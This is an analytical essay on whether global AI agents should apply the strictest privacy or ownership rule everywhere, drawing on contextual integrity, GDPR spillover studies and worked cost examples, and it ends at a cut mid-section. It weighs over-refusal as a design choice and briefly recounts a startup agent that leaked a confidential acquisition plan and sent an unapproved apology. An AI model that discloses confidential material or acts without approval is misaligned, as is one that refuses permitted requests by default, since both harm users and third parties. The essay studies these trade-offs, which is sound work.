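# Applying the strictest ownership or privacy rule everywhere as a default for global AI agents

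## What the strictest-everywhere rule tells an agent to do

A global AI agent is an AI system that takes actions (sending, booking, copying, buying, lending) for users in many countries. Countries differ over who may use another person's things and who may learn about another person's affairs, so the agent often faces conflicting rules about the same request. Under the strictest-everywhere rule, it finds the most restrictive ownership or privacy rule in any place and follows that rule in every place. Few authors discuss this exact policy. Most of the evidence concerns similar policies in company practice and law, so applying it to agents takes some inference.

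Suppose an assistant has access to its user's email, files and car app. The user manages a small team and has relatives and colleagues in several countries. A cousin writes to ask for the car over the weekend. A colleague in a different office asks what another employee earns, which is listed in a budget spreadsheet on the user's drive. The assistant could unlock the car and send the salary figure.

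The right answer depends partly on where these people are. The customs in this example are invented but ordinary. In the cousin's town, adult relatives take each other's cars and mention it afterwards. In the user's city, nobody drives a car without the owner's express permission, and the insurer wants the driver's name beforehand. In the colleague's country, anyone may look up what a neighbour earns. In the third employee's country, a manager who passed on that employee's salary without consent would break the law.

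The same product can face different rules in different countries. Carter's conference slides, *Your AI Doesn't Know Where It Is*, describe an AI recruitment tool that analyses the faces and speech of candidates in Sydney, Singapore and Bangkok. Carter reads Thai law as clearly requiring explicit consent from each candidate, and considers the Australian and Singaporean positions less strict and partly unsettled.

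### The basic terms

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that independently take actions towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the overwhelming majority of agent providers serve more than one jurisdiction.

An ownership norm is a law or custom governing who may use, take, lend or copy a thing, or exclude others from it. The thing can be a car or a photograph. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a coding agent that copies a photograph into a website. A privacy norm is a law or custom governing which information about a person may pass to whom, and on what terms. Many of these norms aren't set by statute. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of not asking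 coworkers, even friends, about their salaries, and notes that norms may vary over time and across cultures.

A default is what the agent does when nobody has given it a more specific instruction. The user can settle the car question by telling the assistant that the cousin may always have the keys. The salary question is harder, because someone other than the user has the most at stake. The agent also cannot ask someone every time. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, expect that requests for consent at every step would fail because people would learn to click through them, as they have with cookie banners.

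Jurisdiction here means a territory with its own law. Lawyers also use the word for a court's authority to hear a case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) separates that authority from applicable law, the question of which country's rules govern the dispute. An assistant deciding whether to send a salary figure faces a question of applicable law, and also one of unwritten custom.

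### Contextual integrity and the salary request

Contextual integrity is Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing as the norms of its context allow. A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare or education, with its own roles and purposes. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, hold that a description of a flow is incomplete and ambiguous unless it gives values for five parameters. For the salary request they might be:

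- **Sender:** the user, acting as a manager, through the assistant.
- **Recipient:** the colleague, who has no part in setting pay.
- **Subject:** the third employee.
- **Type of information:** a salary.
- **Terms of transmission** (Nissenbaum's "transmission principle"): the finance office shared the figure in confidence, for budgeting.

A change in any one of these makes a different flow, and *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) concludes that one must then ask again whether the flow is justified. If the recipient is the tax authority instead of the colleague, a duty to report may replace secrecy; Nissenbaum notes that the US Internal Revenue Service requires citizens to reveal their earnings. If the third employee has agreed to share pay figures with colleagues, the terms have changed, and the colleague can be given the number.

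*Capable but Careless* (2026) builds tests for computer-using agents from the same parameters. Some scenarios contain material that suits one recipient but not another. Others test whether an agent given a vague instruction, such as "send the open tabs", hands over everything it can see. A third group puts forbidden items next to the target on the screen. In the running example, those items would be the other rows of the spreadsheet.

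Location is not one of the five parameters, and Nissenbaum cautions against thinking of contexts in spatial terms at all. Place matters indirectly, because it helps determine whose norms the values of those parameters must satisfy, so the same five values can be acceptable in one society but not in another.

A strict default fits this theory awkwardly. Nissenbaum states that there is no presumption in favour of holding information back, so withholding a figure that should have been shared does nothing for privacy. Engelmann and Nissenbaum add that some information flows have no governing norm, so it can be indeterminate whether they are appropriate. They also hold that a privacy norm is legitimate only insofar as it supports the purposes and values of its context. A very strict rule can fail to do that. Any case for the strictest-everywhere rule therefore has to rest on something other than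 equating privacy with withholding information.

The theory covers only information. One can extend it to the car by analogy, listing an owner, a borrower, a thing, a use and the terms of the loan.

### The procedure

The rule has three steps:

1. Collect the rules that might apply.
2. Rank them by restrictiveness.
3. Obey the top one, whatever the location.

Collecting the laws that might apply is more work than it sounds. Svantesson, in *Are we Stuck in an Era of Jurisdictional Hyper-Regulation?*, uses the term "contextual legal system" for all the legal rules, from whatever source, that purport to apply to a person's conduct in a given setting. A social media post about someone else can bring in the laws of the poster's location, residence and citizenship, as well as US law, since most of the big platforms are based there. It can also bring in the laws of the other person's location, residence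 and citizenship, and perhaps those of further countries where that person has a reputation to protect. More laws can come from the countries where contacts read the post, where others repost it, and where the cloud provider stores it. An email involves fewer laws, but still several. *European Union Claims of Jurisdiction over the Internet* gives the example of one sent from Sweden to Luxembourg about a person in Russia. The salary reply also has its sender, recipient and subject in three different countries.

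A developer with users everywhere can do this search once, in advance, for the whole world. Any rule might apply to some user, so the developer lists every rule, and the agent can then ignore location.

The invented customs are easy to rank. One town lets relatives take the car, a second requires the owner's permission, and a third requires permission and a named driver on the insurance. Each allows fewer loans than the one before, so the insurance rule is the strictest. For the salary, requiring consent is stricter than treating pay as public record. The assistant therefore asks the cousin for insurance details, even in the town where relatives would find the question insulting. It also refuses the colleague unless the third employee consents, even if all three people live where pay is public.

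Real rules can't always be ranked by strictness like this, and some contradict each other outright. Svantesson also distinguishes laws that only prohibit certain acts from laws that require action. An agent can obey any number of prohibitions by doing nothing, but it would then breach any law that requires it to act.

### Three versions

People tend to run together three policies that give different answers.

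One way to apply the rule is to pick a jurisdiction with a reputation for strictness and have the agent follow its rules everywhere. The familiar model is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which firms voluntarily extend to customers elsewhere as part of the Brussels effect. McGruer, in *Privacy, AI and the need for a coherent global baseline*, describes the GDPR as the baseline on which privacy practitioners around the world have come to rely, and asks what happens if the EU modifies it, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025. An agent built this way would face the same problem, because its worldwide default changes whenever one legislature amends its law. The copied rules may also not be the strictest on every point. A country could be strict about salaries but relaxed about cars, and the agent would copy both attitudes.

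**Combining every prohibition found anywhere.** The agent takes the salary rule from one country and the car rule from another. The closest thing to a worked-out defence is *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a company preprint on Canadian AI regulation, which recommends controls that satisfy all potentially applicable requirements. Etemad gives three reasons. Nobody can be sure which law applies where federal and provincial powers overlap. The requirements mostly add to one another, so meeting them all costs less than paying lawyers to find the minimum. Many of the controls are worth having anyway.

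Etemad distinguishes this from meeting only the most stringent requirement, and warns that the narrower approach can leave a firm in breach of local mandates. For example, Ontario requires information about a public body's AI system to be published, while Quebec requires that a person be told about an automated decision. Meeting the harder of these duties does not satisfy the other. An agent that follows the strictest rule therefore complies with all the rules only when that rule includes everything the others require.

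Canada is also a favourable case for the strictest-everywhere rule. Etemad found only two potential conflicts among 127 requirements in five jurisdictions, and attributes this partly to deliberate harmonisation by the country's privacy commissioners. The requirements also concern documentation and oversight inside organisations, rather than everyday questions such as whether to lend a relative a car. Rules across the whole world are not harmonised in this way, and a combined list would give the agent a set of customs that no society follows.

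An agent could **use the strict rule only when it can't work out where the relevant people are**. When it can, it follows the local norm, so the cousin gets the car on the terms of the cousin's town if the loan takes place there. This is no longer strictly a strictest-everywhere rule, since location now changes the answer, but it is just as cautious when the location is unknown.

### The case for the rule

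The most practical argument for the rule is that an agent that gives the same answer everywhere does not need to know where the people and systems involved are. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might be relevant to an AI system: where it operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, deployer, user and people affected by its actions are. They add that it is unclear who has the authority to choose among these. Geolocation data and contract terms can help, but the assistant cannot learn from either where the third employee lives. Svantesson similarly argues that someone who writes a post may never be able to fully establish, at the time of posting, where its readers are.

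A single worldwide rule is also easier to audit. Jenkins and colleagues report on a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026, where thirty experts mapped security and privacy problems in AI agents. They conclude that without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do, organisations cannot meaningfully measure compliance, spot deviations or attribute fault. A worldwide rule supplies such a boundary. An auditor can send the salary request from forty countries and expect the same refusal each time, whereas local rules would require an up-to-date record of the correct response for each country.

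Research on protecting what users type into language models also tends to favour a single rule. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on the subject and found that more than three-quarters proposed one framework for every use, as did all 11 publicly available tools they examined. They attribute this to one system now handling a vast range of tasks, which makes a single privacy framework the most accessible option. They think this is a mistake that gives users a false sense of security. They studied users' prompts rather than disclosures by agents, but the objection applies to agents too, because an auditor can confirm that forty refusals match without learning whether any of them was right.

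Both of these arguments support a uniform rule, whether strict or lax, because a uniformly lax rule would also need no location data and would be just as easy to check. Two other good reasons favour the strictest rule.

One reason for a strict default is that it protects third parties. The user chose the assistant and the colleague chose to write to it, but the third employee did neither. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent governs effects on bystanders who never interacted with the agent, and leave the question open. A strict default gives the absent person the protection of the most protective rule available, without anyone having to ask.

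Some disclosures are also impossible to undo. In an example from the same workshop, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the restaurant still has the address. Gardhouse and colleagues recount a 2025 incident in which a startup's agent told an outside party about a confidential plan to acquire a company. The agent then sent an unapproved apology, which did not retrieve the information. A refusal is usually easier to repair, because the assistant can withhold the salary figure today and send it tomorrow.

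A little arithmetic shows how much work this asymmetry can do. Let *p* be the probability that the norm really governing the case forbids the disclosure. Let *L* be the harm from leakage, meaning disclosure of something the agent should have withheld in that context, and *D* the harm from over-refusal, meaning refusal of a legitimate request. Disclosing has an expected cost of *pL*, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Withholding is the better choice whenever

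*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*).

If a leak is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the agent should withhold information whenever the chance that sharing it is prohibited exceeds 1 per cent. The agent doesn't know where the third employee is, so the chance is probably higher than that.

For the car, by contrast, *L* and *D* may be about equal, because cars are usually returned and a cousin stranded for the weekend has a real grievance. If so, the threshold is one half, and a single strict custom somewhere in the world is nowhere near enough to justify a refusal. By this reasoning, the case for the rule is considerably stronger for privacy than for ownership.

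The result also depends on how much the agent knows about location. If the assistant has good evidence that everyone involved lives where salaries are public, and that no other country's law applies to the exchange, *p* is close to zero and the inequality favours sending the figure. An assistant following the fallback version would send it. A developer who wants it to refuse even then has to argue that agents judge location so badly, or that auditors need uniformity so much, that the assistant should disregard the evidence.

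## Why firms apply one region's data rules worldwide, and whether AI agents are alike

Companies that sell in many countries faced a version of this choice long before AI agents existed. A firm subject to a strict law in one market can follow it only there, or follow it for every customer without tracking where each one lives. Frankenreiter recounts in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) that in spring 2018, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies to prepare for the GDPR and applied them to users everywhere, including Americans. This went further than the law required, because the GDPR does not generally cover dealings between a company and a customer who are both outside the EU.

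If large firms find one strict rule cheaper than many local ones, a developer of global AI agents may too. But these two companies are unusual, and their example alone doesn't show how common the practice is or why firms adopt it.

### Bradford's five conditions

The standard explanation comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its standards abroad without help from international institutions or other governments. In a later book, she names five conditions for this: market size, regulatory capacity, strict standards, inelastic targets and non-divisibility.

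Market size matters because a firm can escape a rule by leaving the market. In the Global Finance interview *How the European Union Rules the World*, Anu Bradford described the EU as a market of over 500 million relatively wealthy consumers, which few companies can afford to abandon. Regulatory capacity is the ability to write workable rules and enforce them. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) notes that maximum fines for privacy violations before the GDPR ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the member state. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The standards also have to be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respect, or applying them abroad would change nothing.

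A target is inelastic if it can't easily move out of the regulator's reach. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) contrasts diners, who don't leave the EU when restaurant meals become more expensive, with hedge funds, which may move their assets elsewhere to avoid a costly EU rule on derivatives. Non-divisibility means that a firm can't behave differently in different markets, or that doing so would cost more than it saves.

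Most of the world's strict rules don't spread in this way, because the jurisdictions that adopt them lack the necessary market size or regulatory capacity. Frankenreiter observes that when a small jurisdiction adopts a high standard, a multinational will often do best to follow it only there. The strictest-everywhere rule would instead apply that standard to every user on earth, even if it were a single city's insurance requirement, as in the car example, or an unwritten custom that no agency enforces. The behaviour of firms is therefore a precedent for copying one large regulator, but hardly one for combining every prohibition found anywhere.

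### When one strict version is cheaper

Non-divisibility depends largely on the differentiation cost, which is the extra cost of treating people in different jurisdictions differently. A firm might have to pay for a second production line, a second set of contracts, or a system that records where each piece of customer data came from. Frankenreiter calls it a "cost-based California effect" when this cost leads a firm to follow the strictest standard everywhere. The usual example is California's emission limits for cars. Many writers assume that carmakers build all their American cars to those limits because making two versions would cost more.

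Extending the strict rule costs money too, so the firm has to compare. Let *n* be the number of customers in lenient markets, *c* the added yearly cost of giving one of them the strict treatment, and *F* the yearly cost of running two versions. Extending the strict rule is cheaper when

*cn* < *F*.

Suppose the strict law gives customers the right to have their data deleted, honouring it costs €2 per customer per year, and a system for telling customers in strict and lenient markets apart costs €1 million per year. If the firm has 500,000 customers in lenient markets, extending the right to them costs the same as running the system.

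| Invented firm | Customers in strict market | Customers in lenient markets | Cost of extending | Cost of two versions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200,000 | 200,000 | €0.4m | €1m | Extend |
| Medium, mostly strict market | 1.6m | 400,000 | €0.8m | €1m | Extend |
| Medium, mostly lenient markets | 400,000 | 1.6m | €3.2m | €1m | Two versions |
| Large | 10m | 10m | €20m | €1m | Two versions |

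If firms extend the strict rule to save money, those that do so should mostly be small or do most of their business in the strict market. Frankenreiter derives the same two predictions and later tests them.

A firm deciding whether to apply the strictest rule worldwide can ignore fixed compliance costs, such as writing the deletion software, because it has to pay them for the strict market anyway. But it needs to count lost sales. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that outside the EU a compliant product competes with non-compliant ones, so a rule that makes the product worse or more expensive can drive customers away.

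To show who gains and who loses, Frankenreiter imagines a company that is the only maker of widgets in two neighbouring jurisdictions, Columbiana and East Atlantica. Widgets are traditionally plastic, which some people consider a health hazard. Steel widgets are harmless, but they cost more to make and have no other advantage. East Atlantica passes a law that allows only steel widgets. Columbiana has no such law, and its consumers won't pay more for steel.

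The company could make both kinds of widget, or it could choose not to sell in East Atlantica. But if making both would require a second factory, making only steel ones may be cheapest. East Atlantica's consumers then gain, because they would have had steel widgets anyway and don't have to help pay for the second factory. Columbiana's consumers lose, because they pay more for a product they didn't want, even though their own law still allows the cheaper one.

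The cousin's town in the car example is in Columbiana's position. Relatives there would have to produce insurance details for a loan that local custom leaves to the family. The loss appears as a higher price with widgets, but with an agent no price changes, and the developer notices the loss only if users complain or leave. Some of the loss also falls on people who aren't customers, like the cousin. A developer who compares *cn* with *F* therefore counts the whole saving but only part of the loss, and will choose the strict rule too often.

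The same mechanism can also spread a rule regardless of its merits. Frankenreiter writes in ProMarket that the process that might give Americans better privacy might also make businesses censor free speech.

### Three studies of the GDPR

The GDPR is a good test of whether firms apply one region's data rules worldwide, because it covers a large market, carries heavy fines and applies to services that operate across borders. Three research teams have studied what happened where it doesn't legally apply, and their results seem to conflict.

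Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites about once a week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and had operators outside the EU. The other 336 were leading sites for German and British users. Outsiders can rarely see what a company does with data, so Frankenreiter used the policies as a proxy. This proxy is fairly good because a company that breaks its published policy risks action by the US Federal Trade Commission.

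Between early April and early July 2018, the average length of the US policies rose about 17 per cent, from 3,405 to 3,973 words, while the policies on the European sites grew by almost 60 per cent. In a subset of 67 services with separate policies for Americans and Europeans, about half added noticeably more new text to the European one. Amazon, for instance, rewrote the policy on its European sites and left the American one unchanged.

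Longer policies didn't necessarily benefit Americans. Pinterest's US policy listed rights to see, correct and delete one's data, but offered them only to users in the European Economic Area. In a word count, this would look like a change for everyone, so Frankenreiter also used policies from 246 sites that coders had checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements. For each requirement, the coders recorded whether the policy met it for everyone, for nobody, or only for people in the EU.

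In October 2018 the 150 US sites in this group met an average of 2.98 requirements for European visitors and 1.23 for American ones. Fifty-two sites met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found something very different. They too used hand-coded policies, taken from the US-facing and EU-facing websites of the same firms, and 75 per cent of the firms used one policy for both. The sample was 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers. Firms extended terms that were cheap to honour to Americans more readily than expensive ones, which fits the cost explanation, but the strongest predictor was whether the firm had a physical presence in the EU. The researchers suggest that compliance staff in European offices pass their norms and expertise on to American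 colleagues.

Peukert and colleagues measured what websites did instead of what they promised. Web pages often send requests to other companies' servers, which supply advertising, visitor statistics or videos, and these third-party requests can show those companies who is visiting. The team tracked the requests on more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. The GDPR applies if either the website or its audience is in the EU, but the team found that third-party requests also fell when neither was.

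The effect on sites with non-EU audiences was small and brief. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), an earlier version of the research, estimates that the number of outside domains a site contacted fell by 2.4 per cent for these sites and by 8.1 per cent for sites with EU audiences. An average site contacted about nine such domains, according to a survey cited in the paper, so 2.4 per cent is roughly one domain fewer for every five sites. Within four months of the GDPR taking effect, the sites with non-EU audiences were back at their previous level. The reduction in third-party cookies, the small files that let an outside company recognise a returning visitor, looked more durable.

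### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Frankenreiter counted rights that a user could invoke, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis compared the policies that firms showed to the two groups, and Peukert and colleagues counted technical connections. Pinterest had a single policy for all its users but gave some of them more rights, so it would look uniform on Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's measure and divided on Frankenreiter's. Policies like Pinterest's may explain part of the 75 per cent, but we can't tell from the percentage how many of the shared policies contain such clauses.

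The samples also differ. Frankenreiter's US group consists of very popular websites, some of which do little business in Europe. A European presence strongly predicted uniformity, so a sample with more multinationals that have European offices would probably show more of it.

Some parts of a service are also harder to divide by region than others. A company can restrict a deletion right to Europeans by adding a sentence to its policy, but removing an advertising company's code from a page for only some visitors takes more work. Frankenreiter accepts that a study of policies would miss changes to a page's code. Peukert and colleagues compared what visitors in different places received from 775 sites, and found that the number of third parties fell by almost the same amount for visitors in the EU (16.7 per cent) and in the United States (16.6 per cent). Page design can still be divided to some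 extent, since Frankenreiter cites research by Dabrowski and co-authors in which many websites used cookies differently for European visitors.

None of this shows that cost was the reason. To test that, Frankenreiter examined which of the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users gave Americans and Europeans the same protection. If the cost of keeping separate policies were decisive, smaller sites and those with the largest share of European visitors should have been more likely to do so. The share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely to protect both groups equally. In the model, an online shop with about 22 million monthly visits has a 23.5 per cent chance of having one protective policy for everyone, compared with 40.2 per cent for a shop with 113 million.

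Peukert and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest changes among less popular websites, as the cost condition would predict. Both findings can be true. A small site may keep one version because it can't afford two, while nearly all the sites in Frankenreiter's sample are large enough to afford two and so must have another reason for uniformity. Legal uncertainty may also have contributed, since many firms outside the EU could not be sure in 2018 whether the GDPR covered them. However, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no evidence that firms protected Americans because they feared regulators would apply a US-facing policy to Europeans.

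Frankenreiter's measure seems the most relevant of the three for a developer thinking about agents, because the question is what an agent will do for a particular person who asks. That is closer to a deletion right than to the code behind a web page. On that measure, most US services that improved their terms for Europeans did not extend the improvements to Americans.

### Reputation and demand

A firm may also extend a strict rule because customers like it. In Frankenreiter's model, a dating or adult website with 22 million monthly visits has an 80.6 per cent chance of offering everyone the same stronger protection, against 23.5 per cent for the online shop. Users of dating and adult sites have more to lose from exposure, so a promise of privacy matters more to them. Difficulty in telling Americans from Germans probably doesn't explain the gap, since dating sites are unlikely to find this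 harder than shops do. The largest companies may have had a similar motive if the public worries more about data held by powerful firms, or they may have hoped to persuade American politicians that new legislation was unnecessary.

Double standards can themselves embarrass a company. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that Nestlé was criticised for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They expect AI companies to be especially exposed to such complaints because the press is eager to criticise them and their employees have protested before.

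A firm's motive for extending a rule affects who benefits. If enough of Columbiana's shoppers were willing to pay for steel widgets, the company would sell them there without making its customers worse off overall, and could keep selling plastic ones to the rest. A rule extended to meet customer demand is also easier to reverse. In April 2018, Airbnb's US policy let any user request erasure of personal information. By January 2019, the offer applied only "in certain jurisdictions".

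Facebook stated that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned the feature on. Europeans had to opt in, but the feature was on by default for many Americans. This was among the allegations that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. A developer who advertises one worldwide standard for an agent would take on the same risk, because a regulator can hold a company to a promise that no law required it to make.

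Concern for reputation would lead developers to adopt some strict rules but not others. Users might well pay for an assistant that never gives out a home address, but few would probably pay for one that demands insurance details from their relatives. Customer demand also offers little protection to third parties such as the employee in the salary example, who has no subscription to cancel. The developer has a commercial reason to protect that employee mainly if a leak might lead to a lawsuit or a scandal.

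Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a few dominant firms can more easily agree on a strict standard, because none of them then loses customers to a laxer rival. Their example is the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech online, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide. If a handful of developers came to supply most agents, they could do the same, and users who disliked the constant refusals would have no laxer agent to switch to.

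### Regional settings for AI products

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal and GPT-3 was a state-of-the-art language model. They expected parts of the Act to influence products sold outside Europe, particularly those it classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They did not discuss agents that lend cars or answer colleagues' emails, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning.

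Much of their analysis depends on how early a developer has to split a product into two versions, which they call forking. A rule about training data forces an early fork, because the developer may have to collect different data and train a second model. Training is expensive. They cite an estimate of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and note that the computing power used to train leading models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. Once a company has trained a model that meets the strict market's rules, it has good reason to sell that model everywhere.

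Other rules let a firm build one product for every region and then change it only where the rule applies. If one region's law requires a chatbot to tell people that it is a machine, the developer can add a line to the interface there without changing the model. Tesla similarly used a software update to reduce what Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, could do in Europe after the rules on such systems were revised in 2018. Cars elsewhere kept the full version.

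An agent's ownership and privacy norms could be hard or easy to vary by region, depending on how the developer implements them. A developer might train the model to refuse any request for someone's salary. The refusal would then apply in every country the model serves, and removing it where pay is public might take further training. Or the developer might put the norm in a regional setting, such as an instruction about salaries or a permission on the tool that unlocks the car. Changing that setting takes very little work, provided someone knows the local norm and the model follows the instruction.

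A late fork therefore keeps *F* small. It may be smaller still for agents that already need regional versions for other reasons. An agent that makes bookings and purchases has to work with local shops, currencies and payment services. China, India and Indonesia also require companies to process or store certain data inside the country. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that a company that already maintains separate versions is more likely to keep them separate when a strict new rule arrives.

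A strict law can even require systems to vary by region. The proposed AI Act required the data behind a high-risk system to reflect the geographical setting where it would be used. They warn that if this clause were read strictly, so that a system for Europe had to learn only from European data, it would hinder the spread of EU-compliant products. A developer can hardly apply such a rule worldwide by giving every country the European version.

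If the strictest-everywhere rule saved firms only the expense of writing regional settings, the cost argument for it would be weak, because even a modest amount of over-refusal would outweigh the saving.

### Tasks that cross borders

But the developer also has to find out which setting applies. This is fairly easy for a website, because location technology can place most visitors in a country, and an online shop also has the customer's delivery address. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of identifying a customer's jurisdiction to be low and mostly fixed, because a good-faith check, such as looking at the customer's IP address or selling through a regional app store, would probably be enough.

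These methods all locate the customer, but an agent's task may depend on where someone else lives. The salary request involves the user, the colleague who asks and the employee whose pay is at issue. Suppose each of them lives in a country where pay is either public or confidential, and the rule of the employee's country applies. Of the eight possible combinations, a setting based on the user's location gets four wrong. The assistant leaks the figure in two of them and refuses needlessly in the other two. In practice, colleagues often live in the same country, so mistakes would be rarer, but they would be concentrated in the international cases that the developer wanted a policy for.

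The agent could try to find out where the employee is, but it would have to do this for each task, whereas a developer only has to build a regional setting once. The agent may have to search the user's files or interrupt the user with a question, and it would gather more personal information about someone who has never dealt with it. It will also make mistakes. Siegmann and Anderljung include the cost of misidentifying people in the cost of differentiation, and note that it rises with the penalty for a mistake.

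A rough calculation shows when location checks are worth the effort. Suppose an agent receives 100 salary requests and should refuse 30 of them. Each needless refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, each leak as 99 (the ratio in the earlier example), and each location check as 0.1.

An agent under the strictest-everywhere rule refuses all 100 requests, 70 of them needlessly, and leaks nothing, for a total of 70 units. Checks add 10 units for an agent that follows local norms. If that agent misjudges the location in 5 per cent of cases, it also leaks 1.5 salaries and needlessly refuses 3.5 requests on average, for a total of 162, so the strict agent does much less harm. If the error rate is 1 per cent, the local agent's total falls to about 40, and it becomes the better choice. The two are level at just under 2 per cent.

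The result for the car depends less on the error rate. If a wrongful loan is no worse than a wrongful refusal and the other figures stay the same, the local agent's total is 15 even at the 5 per cent error rate, compared with 70 for the strict agent.

The difficulty of locating people is therefore a better argument for a strict default than the expense of maintaining regional versions, which people usually think of when they make the comparison with the GDPR. But an assistant with access to the company's staff directory can look up the third employee's office, and may well get the country right more than 98 times in 100.

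## When one rule can be called stricter than another

A developer who applies the strictest rule everywhere has to know which rule is strictest. The car customs were easy to rank, and the calculations about refusals and leaks assumed a ranking. But many pairs of laws can't be ranked, because each forbids something the other allows.

### Rules as sets of permitted actions

We can treat each rule as the set of actions it permits. Rule *A* is stricter than rule *B* when *B* permits every action that *A* permits and at least one more. In symbols, this is *A* ⊂ *B*, where ⊂ means "is a proper subset of".

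Take the colleague's request for the third employee's salary, and suppose the employee hasn't consented to anything. The assistant could send the exact figure, the employee's pay band or the average for the employee's team, or it could send nothing. Here are four invented national rules for this request:

| Rule | Exact figure | Pay band | Team average | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
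| No exact figures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Averages only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bands only | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The bands-only country forbids averages because, in a small team, someone who knows the other salaries can work out the missing one by subtraction.

"No exact figures" is stricter than "open pay", and "averages only" and "bands only" are both stricter than "no exact figures". But neither "averages only" nor "bands only" is stricter than the other. Each permits two actions, but they aren't equally strict in any useful sense, because an assistant that obeyed one could still break the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks some pairs but not others a partial order.

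Unranked pairs become more common as the number of possible actions grows. Suppose that sending nothing is always legal, and that a rule may allow or forbid each of the other actions. With three other actions there are eight possible rules, and the set definition ranks 19 of the 28 pairs. With ten other actions there are 1,024 possible rules, and it ranks only about 11 per cent of the pairs. Real laws can probably be ranked more often than this, because legislators don't write them at random and often copy each other, but a developer can't assume that they can be.

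The definition measures how little choice a rule leaves the agent. For rules that only prohibit disclosure, this matches the ordinary meaning of a strict privacy rule. But a law that requires the assistant to send the exact figure counts as stricter than "open pay" because it permits only one action, even though people wouldn't ordinarily call it strict about privacy.

Frankenreiter compares laws in much the same way, by imagining that one transaction fell under several countries' laws at once and asking whether those laws would treat it differently. Because the test is hypothetical, a developer can use it to compare two countries' salary rules even if no message ever falls under both. Frankenreiter then separates three cases. In the terms used here, two rules are nested if one permits every action the other permits. They overlap if they permit some of the same actions but each also permits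 actions the other forbids. They are mutually exclusive if no action is permitted under both.

### Nested rules

If the rules are nested, one of them is the strictest, and an agent that obeys it obeys the rest. Copyright terms are a good example because they differ mainly in length. The Berne Convention, the main international agreement on copyright, protects a work for the author's life plus 50 years, according to the treaty text in IPPT's *Article 7*. Countries may set longer terms, and most of Europe protects works for life plus 70 years. Mexico extended its term to life plus 100 years in 2003, in a decree that WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, publishes in English translation.

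Suppose an author died in 1960 and each term runs to the end of a calendar year:

| Pure rule | Anyone may copy the work from |
|---|---|
| Life plus 50 | 2011 |
| Life plus 70 | 2031 |
| Life plus 100 | 2061 |

Someone who waits until 2061 to copy the work breaks none of the three rules, so life plus 100 years is the strictest. As of December 2026, a user in a life-plus-50 country has been free to copy the work for almost 16 years, but an agent following the strictest term would refuse to copy it for another 34.

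A strictest rule can exist even if some of the other rules cannot be ranked against each other. Frankenreiter points out that it is enough for one jurisdiction's rule to be stricter than all the others. If a fifth country barred the assistant from sending anything about anyone's pay, its rule would be stricter than both "averages only" and "bands only", and the developer would no longer need to compare those two.

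Real copyright terms are more complicated than the pure rules. The transitional articles of the Mexican decree do not mention works whose copyright had already expired. Spain applies an 80-year term to authors who died before 1988, so the work in the example enters the public domain there in 2041. The country with the longest term for books may have a shorter one for something else. Mexico's decree, for example, gives performers 75 years and broadcasters 50.

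A common copyright provision, the rule of the shorter term, can undo the nesting. Copyright treaties let a country limit its protection of a foreign work to the term the work receives at home. Suppose country X protects every work for life plus 70 years, while country Y protects its own authors for life plus 100 years but foreign works only for their home term. If a novelist from Y died in 1960, Y is stricter, because the novels enter the public domain in 2031 in X and in 2061 in Y. If the novelist came from a life-plus-50 country instead, X is stricter, because the novels entered the public domain in Y in 2011 but don't do so in X until 2031.

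An agent can still find the later date for each novel, but the developer can't name either country as the stricter one and copy its law.

### Overlapping rules

The laws of X and Y now overlap, and privacy laws can easily overlap in the same way because they regulate several things at once. Suppose two countries regulate employee records. One has a consent law that requires an employer to get the employee's written consent before sharing a record, but allows the record to be stored on a server anywhere. The other has a storage law that only requires the employer to notify the employee, but the record must stay on a server inside the country.

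| How the employer shares the record | Consent law | Storage law |
|---|---|---|
| Written consent, domestic server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Written consent, foreign server | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Notice only, domestic server | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Notice only, foreign server | Forbidden | Forbidden |

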